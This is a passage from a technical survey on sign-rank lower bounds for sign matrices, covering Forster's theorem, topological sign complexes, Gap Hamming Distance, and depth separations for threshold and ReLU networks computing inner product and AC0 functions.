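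The theorem gives only small lower bounds for the easy tables. The norm of the greater-than table is 1/sin(π/2N), so the bound is N·sin(π/2N), which never exceeds π/2 ≈ 1.57. Since sign-rank is a whole number, it must be at least 2, which is the exact value. For the equality table, the norm is N − 2 when N ≥ 4, so the bound is N/(N − 2), which rounds up to 2, one less than the true value of 3.

### Hadamard matrices

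The norm of a sign matrix is at least √N, so Forster's bound is at most √N. Hadamard matrices reach this maximum. Any two of their rows are perpendicular, meaning they agree in exactly half of the columns, so the matrix stretches every vector by a factor of exactly √N.

The standard example, Sylvester's matrix H_N, has the entry (−1)^(x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ) in row x and column y, so it is the table of inner product mod 2. Its sign-rank is at least √N = 2^(n/2). According to *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026), this was the first lower bound on the sign-rank of an explicit matrix to grow like a power of N. It means that Alice and Bob need at least n/2 bits of communication to compute this function with probability above 1/2, which settled a conjecture that Hardt and Vijayaraghavan trace to Paturi and Simon and to Matthias Krause.

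The true values are larger, at least for small matrices:

| N | Forster's bound for H_N, rounded up | Sign-rank of H_N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 or 7 |
| 32 | 6 | between 7 and 14 |
| 64 | 8 | between 8 and 21 |

Negating and reordering some rows and columns of H_4 gives the four-by-four equality table, so H_4 also has sign-rank 3. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices*, proves that H_8 has sign-rank 5 and that H_16 has sign-rank either 6 or 7.

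The upper bounds are easy to check because Zhang prints integer matrices with five and seven columns whose products have the right signs. For the lower bound of 5, suppose that four dimensions were enough for H_8. The eight column vectors would then have 70 determinants, one for each choice of four columns, and a small perturbation of the vectors makes all of them nonzero. With the first sign fixed, an exhaustive computer search finds 13,888 sign assignments for these determinants that are consistent with the rows of H_8 and the algebraic identities between determinants. The symmetries of H_8 reduce these to seven cases.

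Zhang excludes each of the seven cases by comparing the absolute values of products of determinants. In each identity, three such products add up to zero, so one has the opposite sign to the other two and is larger than either in absolute value. Taking logarithms turns these comparisons into strict linear inequalities. For each case, Zhang gives positive weights with which the inequalities add up to the contradiction 0 > 0.

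The step from 8 to 16 can be proved without a computer. The matrix H_2N consists of four copies of H_N, one of them negated, so each row h of H_N appears in it twice, as (h, h) and as (h, −h). Take a representation of H_2N in r dimensions and fix a column j in the right half. The points for (h, h) and (h, −h) lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane for column j, so some positive combination of them lies on it. That combination still has the signs of h in the left half. Doing this for every h gives a representation of H_N inside the hyperplane, which has r − 1 dimensions. Each doubling of N therefore adds at least 1 to the sign-rank. The resulting bound is larger than Forster's up to N = 32, equal to it at N = 64, and smaller beyond that.

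The remaining upper bounds in the table come from products. If G has the signs of H_N and G′ has the signs of H_M, replacing each entry g of G with the block gG′ gives a matrix that has the signs of H_NM and whose rank is the product of the two ranks. Alon and colleagues apply this to the four-by-four equality table and obtain Hadamard matrices whose sign-rank is at most N^0.79. Starting from the seven columns for H_16 lowers the exponent to log 7/log 16 ≈ 0.70 when N is a power of 16. The true exponent for Sylvester's matrices therefore lies between 0.5 and about 0.70. Alon and colleagues thought it possible that other Hadamard matrices have sign-rank proportional to N, as random matrices do.

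Zhang's computation is unlikely to extend far. Deciding whether a matrix has sign-rank at most 3 is NP-hard, and Frick and colleagues note that it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. One general way to show that such a system has no solution is a sum-of-squares proof, which derives the contradiction that −1 is a sum of squares. Searching for such a proof takes much more computation as the degree of its polynomials grows. *The sum-of-squares complexity of linear-algebraic principles* (Kunisky and Yu, 2026) shows that even for ordinary rank, refuting the claim that a matrix of rank above r factors through r dimensions takes degree exactly 2r + 2. It also derives related lower bounds on the degree for systems that encode sign-rank.

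### Average margin

Forster's proof uses the spectral norm only to bound T from above. The balancing step gives a more general result. Balancing the column vectors instead of the row vectors makes the average of ⟨p, q(y)⟩² over the columns equal 1/r for every row point p. The average of |⟨p, q(y)⟩|, which is the average distance from p to the column hyperplanes, is therefore at least 1/r. Bun and Juvekar call the smallest such average over all rows the average margin of the arrangement. A table of sign-rank r always has an arrangement with average margin at least 1/r, so if no arrangement in any number of dimensions has average margin above m, the sign-rank is at least 1/m.

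The norm is one way to bound m, since the average of |⟨p(x), q(y)⟩| over the whole table is at most ‖F‖/N. Bun and Juvekar credit Hatami and co-authors (2022) with a refinement that also allows the columns to have different weights, which helps when only part of the table is difficult.

Bun and Juvekar bound the average margin without using the norm. For integer vectors a and b with d coordinates, the table for the question "is ⟨a, b⟩ positive?" has sign-rank at most d + 1. They prove that the table for the AND of two such questions, about separate pairs of vectors, has sign-rank 2^Ω(d), provided the coordinates may be as large as 2^(cd) for a certain constant c.

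The proof first replaces the integer vectors with points on a sphere in d dimensions. For any arrangement for the AND, it then averages the arrangement's inner products over all inputs for which the two questions' values of ⟨a, b⟩ are s₁ and s₂. The result is a function H(s₁, s₂) that has one sign in one quadrant of the plane and the opposite sign in the other three. Averaging over all rotations of the sphere also makes H very smooth, so near the origin a polynomial of degree about d/2 approximates it to within 2^(−Ω(d)).

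No polynomial has this pattern of signs. Close to the origin, the terms of lowest degree dominate. When (s₁, s₂) changes to (−s₁, −s₂), those terms either all keep their sign or all reverse it. But the pattern has equal signs in one pair of opposite quadrants and different signs in the other. The polynomial must therefore be zero, which leaves H exponentially small near the origin. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere are nearly perpendicular, so almost all inputs fall in that region, and the average margin is exponentially small. Returning to integer vectors requires a stronger version of the argument, because rounding can change the answer for inputs very close to a boundary.

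OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the first version of this proof, with a weaker exponent, after Bun and Juvekar asked it for ideas on improving an earlier result.

### Shattered columns and one-signed rectangles

Two older bounds are easier to prove but much weaker. One uses the VC dimension. A set of d columns is shattered if all 2^d sign patterns appear in the rows restricted to those columns, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. The sign-rank is at least the VC dimension. To prove this, suppose the table can be represented in r dimensions but has r + 1 shattered columns. The vectors for these columns are linearly dependent, so c₁q₁ + … + c_(r+1)q_(r+1) = 0 for some coefficients that are not all zero. Because the columns are shattered, some row has a plus wherever cᵢ is positive and a minus wherever cᵢ is negative. For the point p of that row, every term cᵢ⟨p, qᵢ⟩ with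 a nonzero coefficient is positive, yet the terms add up to zero, a contradiction.

Shattering d columns takes 2^d different rows, so the VC dimension is at most log₂ N = n. With R = n, the bound on the number of hidden neurons is (n − 1)/(Bn + 1), which is less than one. The VC dimension of H_N is exactly n, so the VC bound is 3 for H_8 and 4 for H_16, the same as Forster's bound after rounding. For n = 100, the VC bound is 100 and Forster's is 2^50.

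The other bound uses rectangles, each formed by any set of rows and any set of columns. If the sign-rank is small, the table must contain a large rectangle with only one sign, as Alon, Pach and co-authors proved in 2005. By a theorem of Andrew and Frances Yao, one can divide r-dimensional space into 2^r regions that hold equal shares of the N row points, so that every hyperplane misses at least one region. By the pigeonhole principle, at least N/2^r of the column hyperplanes miss the same region. Each of these columns has a constant sign on that region's points, and at least half of these columns share the same sign. This gives a one-signed rectangle with about N/2^r rows and N/2^(r+1) columns.

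If the largest one-signed rectangle covers a fraction δ of the table, the sign-rank is therefore at least (log₂(1/δ) − 1)/2. But at least half the entries in any row share a sign and form a one-signed rectangle, so δ is at least 1/(2N) and the bound cannot exceed n/2. This is again too small to show that a network needs even one hidden neuron. In H_N, the entries of a one-signed rectangle with a rows and b columns sum to ab in absolute value, and the norm limits this sum to √N · √(ab). So ab ≤ N, and the rectangle bound for H_N is about (n − 1)/2.

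### Tables without a random-looking part

A random table has a norm of about 2√N, shatters on the order of log N columns and contains no large one-signed rectangle. Each of the three methods works only if the table, or part of it, resembles a random one in one of these ways. Frick and colleagues describe this requirement as having a large pseudorandom piece.

A single large one-signed rectangle makes Forster's bound useless. If it includes a fraction α of the rows and β of the columns, the norm ‖F‖ is at least √(αβ) · N, so the bound N/‖F‖ is at most 1/√(αβ). With half of the rows and half of the columns, the bound is at most 2, however complicated the rest of the table is. Applying the theorem to a smaller part of the table may avoid the rectangle, but this fails if every large part contains another large one-signed rectangle.

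Hatami and co-authors proved in 2022 that such matrices can still have high sign-rank. As Frick and colleagues report the result, there are N by N matrices whose sign-rank is a power of N, but for which none of the three methods gives a lower bound that grows with N.

Points and lines in the plane give tables of this kind. With the points on a grid, N points and N lines can have on the order of N^(4/3) incidences. The table has a row for each line, a column for each point, and a plus where the point lies on the line. Like other tables of geometric relations in a fixed dimension, it has constant sign-rank, so by the rectangle theorem every large part of it contains a one-signed rectangle covering a constant fraction of that part. The sign must be minus, because two different lines share at most one point.

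Suppose each plus is independently changed to a minus with probability 1/2. The all-minus rectangles remain all-minus, so the rectangle bound and Forster's bound still give only constant lower bounds on every large submatrix. The VC dimension is at most 2, because shattering three columns would require two different lines with pluses at the same two points.

The coin tosses can produce 2^(N^(4/3)) different tables, up to a constant in the exponent. By Warren's theorem, only (cN/r)^(2Nr) tables have sign-rank at most r. Most outcomes therefore have sign-rank at least of order N^(1/3)/log N. This is again a counting proof and does not identify a particular table.

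### The sign complex

In April 2026, Frick and colleagues published a method that translates a sign matrix into a geometric shape, the sign complex, and applies topology to it instead of looking for pseudorandomness.

The sign complex of F is built in a space with one axis for each column, where eⱼ is the point at distance 1 along axis j. Each row gives a simplex whose vertices are eⱼ for every column j where the row has a plus and −eⱼ for every column j where it has a minus. This simplex is a segment if F has two columns, a triangle if it has three, and a tetrahedron if it has four. The sign complex consists of these simplices and their mirror images through the origin.

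The two-by-two matrix H_2 has rows (+, +) and (+, −). The first row gives the segment from e₁ to e₂, and the second gives the one from e₁ to −e₂. With their mirror images, these segments form a square around the origin.

Frick and colleagues show that F has sign-rank at most r exactly when some linear map g into r-dimensional space sends no point of the sign complex to 0. Given vectors p(x) and q(j) that represent F, let g(eⱼ) = q(j). Each point in the simplex of row x is a weighted average of the marked points F(x, j)eⱼ, so g sends it to a weighted average of the vectors F(x, j)q(j). These vectors all have a positive inner product with p(x), so their average is not 0. Conversely, if g sends no point of the complex to 0, the image of each row's simplex is a convex set that does not contain the origin, and the point of that set nearest to the origin serves as p(x).

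Dividing g by its length gives a continuous map from the complex to the unit sphere in r dimensions, and this map sends opposite points to opposite points. Topologists call the smallest dimension of a sphere for which such a map exists the Z₂-index. The unit sphere in r dimensions is an (r − 1)-dimensional surface, so

index of the sign complex ≤ sign-rank − 1.

The inequality is useful because topology has tools for proving that no continuous map of this kind exists. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, the best known of these tools, a sphere has no such map to a sphere of lower dimension. In the example of H_2, the square is a deformed circle, which is a sphere of dimension 1. It has no such map to a pair of opposite points, which is the sphere of dimension 0, so the index is 1 and the sign-rank is at least 2.

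The VC bound is a special case. If d columns are shattered, all 2^d simplices on their axes belong to the complex. For d = 3, they are the eight faces of an octahedron, whose surface is a deformed sphere. In general, they form a sphere of dimension d − 1, so the inequality again gives a sign-rank of at least d.

### Gap Hamming Distance

Frick and colleagues apply the method to Gap Hamming Distance, a standard problem in communication complexity. Alice and Bob hold n-bit strings x and y and must decide whether the strings differ in at most k′ positions or in at least n − k′, where k′ < n/2. They know that one of these is true. The table has a plus in the first case and a minus in the second. All other entries are free, so a real matrix may have any value there.

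At most 2k′ + 1 dimensions are needed, because we can represent each string by its first 2k′ + 1 bits, written as ±1, and take the inner product. If x and y differ in at most k′ positions, they agree on a majority of these bits, so the inner product is positive. If they differ in at least n − k′ positions, they disagree on a majority, so it is negative.

The strength of earlier lower bounds depended on the size of k′ relative to n. When k′ is around n/2 − √n, both the VC dimension and Forster's method give a bound proportional to n. When k′ is a fixed fraction of n below one half, such as n/4, those two methods give only constant bounds, but the rectangle bound still grows with n. Once k′ falls to the order of √n, none of the three methods gives a bound that grows with n.

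Hatami, Hosseini and Meng (2023) used the Borsuk–Ulam theorem to close part of this gap. They solved a version of the problem on a sphere and transferred the result to bit strings by a random construction, which gave a bound of order k′/log(n/k′). The bound weakens as n grows and becomes trivial once k′ is well below log n.

The new lower bound is (1 − o(1))2k′, where the o(1) term is of order at most √(log k′/k′). The bound does not depend on n. For k′ = 10,000, the proof shows that the sign-rank is at least about 18,300, and the upper bound is 20,001.

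A simpler argument gives half of this. Consider all faces of dimension at most k′ of the n-dimensional cube whose corners are the n-bit strings. Let ȳ be y with every bit flipped, and map each corner y to the midpoint between e_y and −e_ȳ, so that opposite corners go to opposite points. Two corners of the same face differ in at most k′ positions, so for any corner x of a face, the row for x has a plus at every corner y of that face and a minus at every ȳ. The whole face therefore lands inside a single simplex of the sign complex.

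The faces of dimension at most k′ form a shape in which every sphere of dimension below k′ can be filled in. A k′-dimensional sphere therefore maps into this shape, sending opposite points to opposite points, and from there into the sign complex. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, the sign-rank is at least k′ + 1.

Frick and colleagues gain the missing factor of 2 by using more than the faces of the cube. Any set of corners that pairwise differ in at most k′ positions also maps into one simplex. In a smaller cube whose dimension t is slightly below 2k′, almost all pairs of corners are that close, since two random corners differ in about t/2 positions. By a known theorem, the shape that these sets form then has no holes of dimension below t. Frick and colleagues glue together the shapes for all t-dimensional faces of the large cube and show that this creates no new low-dimensional holes.

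For other matrices, the index can be far below the sign-rank. Frick and colleagues show that it is only of order log N for a random matrix, whose sign-rank is proportional to N. For Sylvester's matrix H_N, where N = 2^n, Zhang finds that the index is exactly n, so the topological bound is n + 1. This is higher than Forster's bound for H_8 (4 instead of 3) and H_16 (5 instead of 4), but lower from N = 64 on.

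Frick and colleagues also asked whether a bounded index forces a bounded sign-rank when the table has no free entries. Zhang proves that the sign-rank is at most 2 when the index is 1, but reports that a bounded index does not force a bounded sign-rank in general. The counterexample is the table of a finite projective plane, a system of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one common line. Its index is 4 in all but the smallest cases, while its sign-rank grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of points.

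The index cannot give a strong lower bound on network size, whether it is applied to Gap Hamming Distance or to any other matrix. The sign-rank of Gap Hamming Distance is at most n, which is too small to require even one hidden neuron. Bun and Juvekar cite a 2026 theorem that the index of any N by N sign matrix is at most of order log² N, which is n² when N = 2^n. The method can therefore prove a lower bound of at most n/B hidden neurons, up to a constant factor.

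## Which functions are easy for three layers but have high sign-rank?

A depth separation requires a function that a small three-layer network can compute and whose table has high sign-rank. Inner product mod 2 is the simplest example. Its table is Sylvester's matrix H_N, which has sign-rank at least 2^(n/2) by Forster's theorem. A three-layer network with a total of 2n + 1 threshold gates computes the function. Razborov and Sherstov's example needs fewer gates, all ANDs and ORs, but its sign-rank is lower and much harder to bound.

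### A three-layer network for inner product

The inputs x and y are strings of 0s and 1s, and position i is a match if xᵢ and yᵢ are both 1. The network must compute whether the number of matches is odd.

The first hidden layer has one gate for each of the n positions. Gate i outputs zᵢ = 1 when xᵢ + yᵢ ≥ 2, which happens only at a match.

The second hidden layer also has n gates, which together count the matches. Gate j outputs tⱼ = 1 when z₁ + … + zₙ ≥ j. If there are s matches, t₁ through tₛ are 1 and the rest are 0.

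The output gate checks whether t₁ − t₂ + t₃ − … ± tₙ is at least 1. If there are s matches, this sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − … with s terms, which is 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even. For x = 1101 and y = 1011, the matches are at positions 1 and 4, so t = (1, 1, 0, 0). The sum is 0 and the network outputs "even".

All the weights are −1, 0 or 1. The second and third layers form the usual two-layer network for parity, which has at most n + 1 units, according to *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks*.

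ReLU neurons can do the same job in the same number. The first layer computes max(0, xᵢ + yᵢ − 1), which is 1 at a match and 0 elsewhere. The second computes max(0, s − j) for j = 0, 1, …, n − 1. The combination

max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − …

then takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, … as s increases.

Even with more layers and unlimited weights, a threshold network can't compute inner product with far fewer gates. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* cites a 1994 proof that the function needs on the order of n threshold gates at any depth. The paper also shows that O(√(n log n)) sigmoid gates are enough if the depth may grow with n.

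The three layers need gates that can count. If the gates are only AND and OR, and each bottom gate reads only two inputs, the smallest three-layer circuit for inner product has size (9/5)^n up to polynomial factors. Göös, Guan and Mosnoi proved the lower bound, and *Optimal Depth-Three Circuits for Inner Product* (2026) gives circuits that match it.

### When the bound begins to bite

A two-layer network with weight bound B needs at least (2^(n/2) − 1)/(Bn + 1) hidden neurons to compute inner product. For n = 100 and B = 100, that is about 1.1 × 10^11 neurons, compared with 201 gates in three layers. The lower bound shrinks as B grows, but even at B = 10 billion the two-layer network needs more than 1,100 neurons.

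For small n the bound is weak. With B = 3:

| n | Two layers: hidden neurons, at least | Three layers: gates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 41 |
| 24 | 57 | 49 |
| 30 | 361 | 61 |
| 40 | 8,666 | 81 |
| 60 | about 5.9 million | 121 |
| 100 | about 3.7 trillion | 201 |

With B = 3, the proof first shows that two layers need more neurons than three layers at n = 24. This threshold is n = 20 for B = 1, n = 28 for B = 10 and n = 37 for B = 100, so allowing weights ten times as large raises it by eight or nine bits.

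### The best two-layer networks for inner product

The proof shows only that at least 17 neurons are needed for n = 20, and known constructions use far more. The traditional one starts from the product of the factors 1 − 2xᵢyᵢ. Each factor is −1 at a match and 1 elsewhere, so the product is −1 exactly when the number of matches is odd. Expanding the product gives a sum over all sets S of positions, where the term for S is (−2)^|S| times the AND of all the bits xᵢ and yᵢ with i in S. One hidden AND gate for each non-empty set gives a two-layer network with 2^n − 1 hidden gates, or 1,048,575 for n = 20.

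Amano (2020), in *On the Size of Depth-Two Threshold Circuits*, gave the first published construction that is exponentially smaller than this. It uses exact threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum equals a given number. With integer weights, an exact gate is the difference of two ordinary threshold gates, because a sum equals 4 when it is at least 4 but not at least 5.

For two positions, two exact gates are enough. Let a = x₁ + y₁ and b = x₂ + y₂, so a position is a match when its sum is 2. Exactly one of the two positions is a match when (a, b) is (2, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2). Of the nine possible pairs, 2a + b = 4 holds only for (2, 0) and (1, 2), and a + 2b = 4 holds only for (0, 2) and (2, 1). If g₁ and g₂ are the exact gates for these equations, then 1 − 2g₁ − 2g₂ is −1 when the number of matches is odd and 1 when it is even.

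For larger n, split the positions into n/2 blocks of two and multiply the n/2 expressions. Each expression has three terms, so the product has 3^(n/2) terms. A typical term is a product of several exact gates. It is 1 only if all their equations hold, which a single exact gate can check. Write each equation as d = 0, where d is the weighted sum minus 4 and so lies between −4 and 2. Then d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0 both hold exactly when d₁ + 5d₂ = 0, because otherwise d₁ would be a non-zero multiple of 5. Further equations get the factors 25, 125 and so on. Replacing every exact gate with two threshold gates gives about 2 · 3^(n/2) hidden gates, or roughly 1.73^n.

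Amano then used a computer to find an expression with eight terms for four positions, where the method above gives nine. This reduces the size to 2 · 8^(n/4), which is O(1.682^n). For n = 20, that is 65,536 hidden gates instead of about a million. In a talk, Amano (2021) pointed out that a better starting block would lower the base further. Thirteen terms for five positions, for example, would bring it to about 1.67. Amano described finding a construction of subexponential size as a challenge.

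These networks are consistent with the sign-rank bound because their hidden weights are very large. In the version built from blocks of two, the weights reach 2 · 5^(n/2 − 1), which is nearly 4 million for n = 20. With B that large, the lower bound on the number of neurons is less than one.

If the output weights have to be small but the hidden weights may be large, the total weight of the terms determines the number of gates, because a term of weight w needs w parallel copies of its gate. Amano found an expression of total weight 13 for four positions, which gives 13^(n/4) gates, or about 1.899^n.

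### A better bound for symmetric gates

Amano also improved on the sign-rank bound for networks of symmetric hidden gates, which respond only to the number of ones among the bits they read. The sign-rank method gives a lower bound of about 2^(n/2)/n for these networks, or roughly 1.414^n/n. Amano's lower bound is (1.5 − ε)^n, up to a constant factor, for every ε > 0.

The argument works directly with the network's real-valued output, written as a sum with one term for each set of input bits that some hidden gate reads. Gates that read the same set can be merged. Let T(n) be the smallest number of terms in any such sum that has the right signs for inner product on n positions.

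When y₁ = 1, the remaining function is inner product on n − 1 positions if x₁ = 0, and its negation if x₁ = 1. Subtracting the sum for x₁ = 1 from the sum for x₁ = 0 therefore gives a sum with the right signs for inner product on n − 1 positions. Terms that do not depend on x₁ cancel, so at least T(n − 1) terms depend on x₁. By the same reasoning, at least T(n − 1) terms depend on x₂.

Now set y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, and compare x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Only the second choice produces a match, so the two remaining functions are again negations of each other, now on n − 2 positions. A term that includes both x₁ and x₂ gets a single 1 from them in either case, so it cancels, as does a term that includes neither. Therefore at least T(n − 2) terms include exactly one of the two bits.

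Adding the three counts and halving gives the number of terms that read x₁ or x₂ or both, so

T(n) ≥ T(n − 1) + T(n − 2)/2.

This recurrence alone forces T(n) to grow like 1.366^n.

Amano's linear program applies the same inequalities to all the bits of k positions at once, with one unknown for each of the 4^k possible sets of bits. Solving it by computer for k up to 10 gives a bound of 1.3808^n, which is below the sign-rank bound. The 2020 paper gives an explicit solution of the dual program for every k, which yields the 1.5. Amano believes that 1.5 is the limit of the method.

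A sharper estimate of the sign-rank could not improve the older method's bound much, because Zhang's matrix for H_16 gives an upper bound on the sign-rank of about N^0.70, which is only 1.63^n.

Amano's paper and talk give these bounds for inner product, apart from polynomial factors:

| Two-layer network | Lower bound | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Small hidden weights, any output weights (THR∘MAJ) | 1.414^n | 2^n |
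| Symmetric hidden gates, any output weights | (1.5 − ε)^n | 2^n |
| Any hidden weights, small output weights (MAJ∘THR) | 2^((1/3 − ε)n), about 1.26^n | 1.899^n |
| Any weights in both layers (THR∘THR) | order n | 1.682^n |

The bound for MAJ∘THR comes from a 1993 argument by Hajnal and colleagues that does not use sign-rank.

### Other questions about the number of matches

Parity changes value every time the number of matches increases by one. More generally, *Unbounded-Error Communication Complexity of Symmetric Functions* (Sherstov, 2007) shows that if a function depends only on the number of matches and changes value c times as that number goes from 0 to n, its sign-rank is 2^c, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

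The upper bound follows from a polynomial of degree c in x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ that changes sign in the right places. Expanding it gives at most about n^c terms, each a function of x times a function of y.

A three-layer network for such a function needs only n + c + 1 gates, because the second layer needs only one gate for each of the c changes in the answer. For example, when n = 10,000, the answer to "Is the number of matches a multiple of 100?" changes 200 times, so 10,201 gates are enough. More generally, testing whether the number of matches is a multiple of √n gives about 2√n changes and a sign-rank that is exponential in √n, up to logarithmic factors. Functions with few changes have low sign-rank. The answer to "Are there at least 50 matches?" changes once, and a network with one hidden layer of n AND gates can compute it.

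### An AND of ORs of ANDs

Razborov and Sherstov's function divides the n positions into m groups of size m², so n = m³. The answer is "yes" if every group contains a match. As a formula, it is an AND of m ORs, each over m² terms of the form xᵢⱼ ∧ yᵢⱼ.

The formula is already a three-layer network, with n AND gates, m OR gates and one AND gate at the output, all with weights of 0 or 1. For m = 5, there are n = 125 positions and the network has 131 gates, while inner product needs 251 for the same n.

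Razborov and Sherstov proved that the sign-rank is 2^Ω(m), or 2^Ω(n^(1/3)). This bound is nearly tight. Adding up the products xᵢⱼyᵢⱼ in each group and multiplying the m sums gives a number that is at least 1 if every group has a match and 0 otherwise, so subtracting 1/2 gives the right signs. Expanding the product gives (m²)^m terms of the form a(x)·b(y), so the sign-rank is at most m^(2m) + 1. The same expansion gives a two-layer network with one hidden AND gate for each way of choosing one position from every group. For m = 5, the network has 5^10 = 9,765,625 hidden gates.

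The function belongs to AC0, the class of functions that AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with constant depth and polynomial size. By a theorem from the 1980s, AC0 does not contain parity, so the high sign-rank cannot come from a parity of many bits inside the function. The best earlier lower bound for AC0 did come from parity. As Razborov and Sherstov explain, AC0 circuits can compute inner product on (log n)^c positions for any constant c, and Forster's theorem then gives a bound larger than any polynomial in n but far from exponential.

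The new function also does not oscillate as parity does. Its formula uses each input bit only once and has no NOT gates, so changing an input bit from 0 to 1 can never change the output from "yes" to "no". Malach and Shalev-Shwartz use circuits of this kind for a separation in which the deep network can also be trained.

On random inputs, however, the function is almost constant. A position is a match with probability 1/4, so a group of m² positions has no match with probability (3/4)^(m²). For m = 5, a network that always outputs "yes" needs no hidden neurons and is correct on about 99.6% of all inputs. The lower bound thus applies to networks that must be correct on every input. For inner product, by contrast, either constant output is wrong on about half of the inputs.

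The imbalance also makes Forster's theorem useless in its original form. Because 99.6% of the entries are positive, the norm of the table is at least 0.99N, so the theorem's lower bound on sign-rank, N/‖F‖, is at most 1.01.

### From polynomial degree to sign-rank

Razborov and Sherstov's proof starts from a simpler function, in which the groups contain single bits instead of pairs. Take m groups of 4m² bits each, and let h be +1 if every group contains a 1 and −1 otherwise. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that any polynomial whose sign matches h on every input has degree at least m.

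Their argument is short. Suppose p is such a polynomial and has degree d. Averaging p over all rearrangements of the bits within each group keeps the signs right, and the result is a polynomial of degree at most d in the numbers of ones z₁, …, zₘ in the groups. Now set

zᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))².

For t = 0, 2, …, 2m, every zᵢ is the square of an odd number, so no group is empty and the polynomial is positive. For t = 1, 3, …, 2m − 1, one of the zᵢ is 0, so the polynomial is negative. All these squares are below 4m², so the groups are large enough. The polynomial has degree at most 2d in t and changes sign 2m times, so d ≥ m.

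This does not yet bound the sign-rank. A polynomial of degree d is a weighted sum of specific features, the products of at most d input bits, whereas a low-rank matrix can use any features.

Linear programming duality supplies the bridge. If no polynomial of degree below d has the signs of h, there is a probability distribution μ on the inputs u such that

Σ μ(u)h(u)p(u) = 0

for every polynomial p of degree below d. A distribution of this kind is a certificate of high degree, because if some such p had the signs of h, no term of the sum would be negative and at least one would be positive.

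We first multiply the entries of the table by weights taken from μ, then apply Forster's method. Positive weights do not change any signs, and they can make the norm much smaller. Razborov and Sherstov generalised Forster's theorem to weighted tables. If a weighted table A has E entries and all but a negligible number of them are at least γ in absolute value, its sign-rank is at least γ√E/(2‖A‖). For an unweighted table, γ is 1 and the bound is the same as Forster's except for the factor of 2.

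The weights therefore have to reduce the norm without being tiny themselves, and an arbitrary certificate μ can fail badly at this. For the OR of a few bits and d = 1, the sum is 0 only if μ puts half of its weight on the single all-zero input. Razborov and Sherstov need a smooth μ, one that spreads its weight widely. They show that for d = m/3, some μ gives every "yes" input at least 8^(−m)/2 times its weight under the uniform distribution. The "no" inputs are rare enough to ignore.

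The proof that μ exists is not constructive. If μ did not exist, duality would give a polynomial of degree below m/3 that is never on the wrong side of zero by more than 1 but exceeds 8^m on some "yes" input. Minsky and Papert's substitution turns this into a polynomial in t that must come within 1 of zero at more well-spaced points than its degree. An interpolation formula limits how large a polynomial can be between such points, and a second interpolation extends the limit to the remaining inputs, which contradicts the value above 8^m.

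The last step turns h into a table using Sherstov's pattern matrix construction. Each row corresponds to a string made of blocks of b bits, one block for each input bit of h. Each column selects one position in every block and specifies whether to flip the bit there. The entry is the value of h on the selected bits, after any flips. In communication terms, Alice holds the string and Bob holds the selections and flips, so only Bob knows which of Alice's bits h depends on.

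The norm of a pattern matrix has an exact formula. Write φ(u) = μ(u)h(u) as a weighted sum of parities of sets S of input bits. The norm of the pattern matrix of φ is √E times the largest value of

|coefficient of S| · b^(−|S|/2).

Large sets thus contribute very little. Small sets would contribute more, but the coefficient of every set with fewer than m/3 bits is 0, because h is uncorrelated under μ with polynomials of low degree. All other coefficients are at most 2^(−q), where q = 4m³ is the number of input bits of h. With b = 10^6, the norm is therefore at most 10^(−m) · 2^(−q) · √E, while almost all entries are at least 8^(−m) · 2^(−q)/2. The sign-rank is at least the ratio

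(10/8)^m / 4.

This pattern matrix is part of the table of an AND of ORs of ANDs. Selecting one bit from a block, with or without a flip, is an OR of ANDs in which Alice supplies each bit and its negation and Bob marks the one he wants. These ORs merge with the ORs of h.

The constants are poor because Razborov and Sherstov fit the pattern matrix for m groups into their function with 4,000,000m groups. With those numbers and weights of at most 1, the division by n + 1 gives a lower bound above one hidden neuron only once n reaches about 10^27. Their theorem shows that the required size grows exponentially in n^(1/3), but unlike the bound for inner product, it gives no useful lower bound for a network of ordinary size.

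### Larger exponents for AC0

The proof depends on how hard it is for polynomials to approximate the function inside a single group, so a harder function gives a larger exponent. *Improved Bounds on the Sign-Rank of AC^0* (Bun and Thaler, 2016) generalizes this. Its construction starts with a function g of k bits that is rarely true and that polynomials of degree below d cannot approximate, in a certain one-sided sense. The OR of about d copies of g, with each input bit replaced by a small gadget shared between Alice and Bob, has sign-rank 2^Ω(d) on n = O(dk) bits.

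If g is the AND of k bits, d is about √k. Then n is about k^(3/2) and d is about n^(1/3), which is Razborov and Sherstov's exponent. For a larger exponent, Bun and Thaler use Element Distinctness, which is true when the numbers encoded in its input are all different. Here d is about k^(2/3), so n is about k^(5/3) and d is about n^(2/5). The circuit still has three layers, because its parts that depend on O(log n) bits can be rewritten with fewer layers. Bun and Thaler also construct the smooth distribution explicitly.

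Bun and Thaler (2021), in *The Large-Error Approximate Degree of AC0*, reached the exponent 1/2 by way of Surjectivity, the question whether a list of numbers contains every value in a given range. Sherstov and Wu then came close to the maximum in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0*. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the logarithm of the sign-rank is at least:

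| Source | Circuit depth | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Razborov and Sherstov | 3 | n^(1/3) |
| Bun and Thaler, 2016 | 3 | n^(2/5) |
| Bun and Thaler, 2021 | 7 | n^(1/2) |
| Sherstov and Wu | 3 | n^(1/2) |
| Sherstov and Wu | 4 | n^(3/5) |
| Sherstov and Wu | 6 | n^(2/3) |
| Sherstov and Wu | 3r | n^(1 − 1/(r + 1)) |
| Sherstov and Wu | 3r + 1 | n^(1 − 1/(r + 1.5)) |

The maximum for any function is n, so the exponent can come as close to 1 as desired if the circuit is deep enough. An exponent of 0.9 takes r = 9 and a depth of 27.

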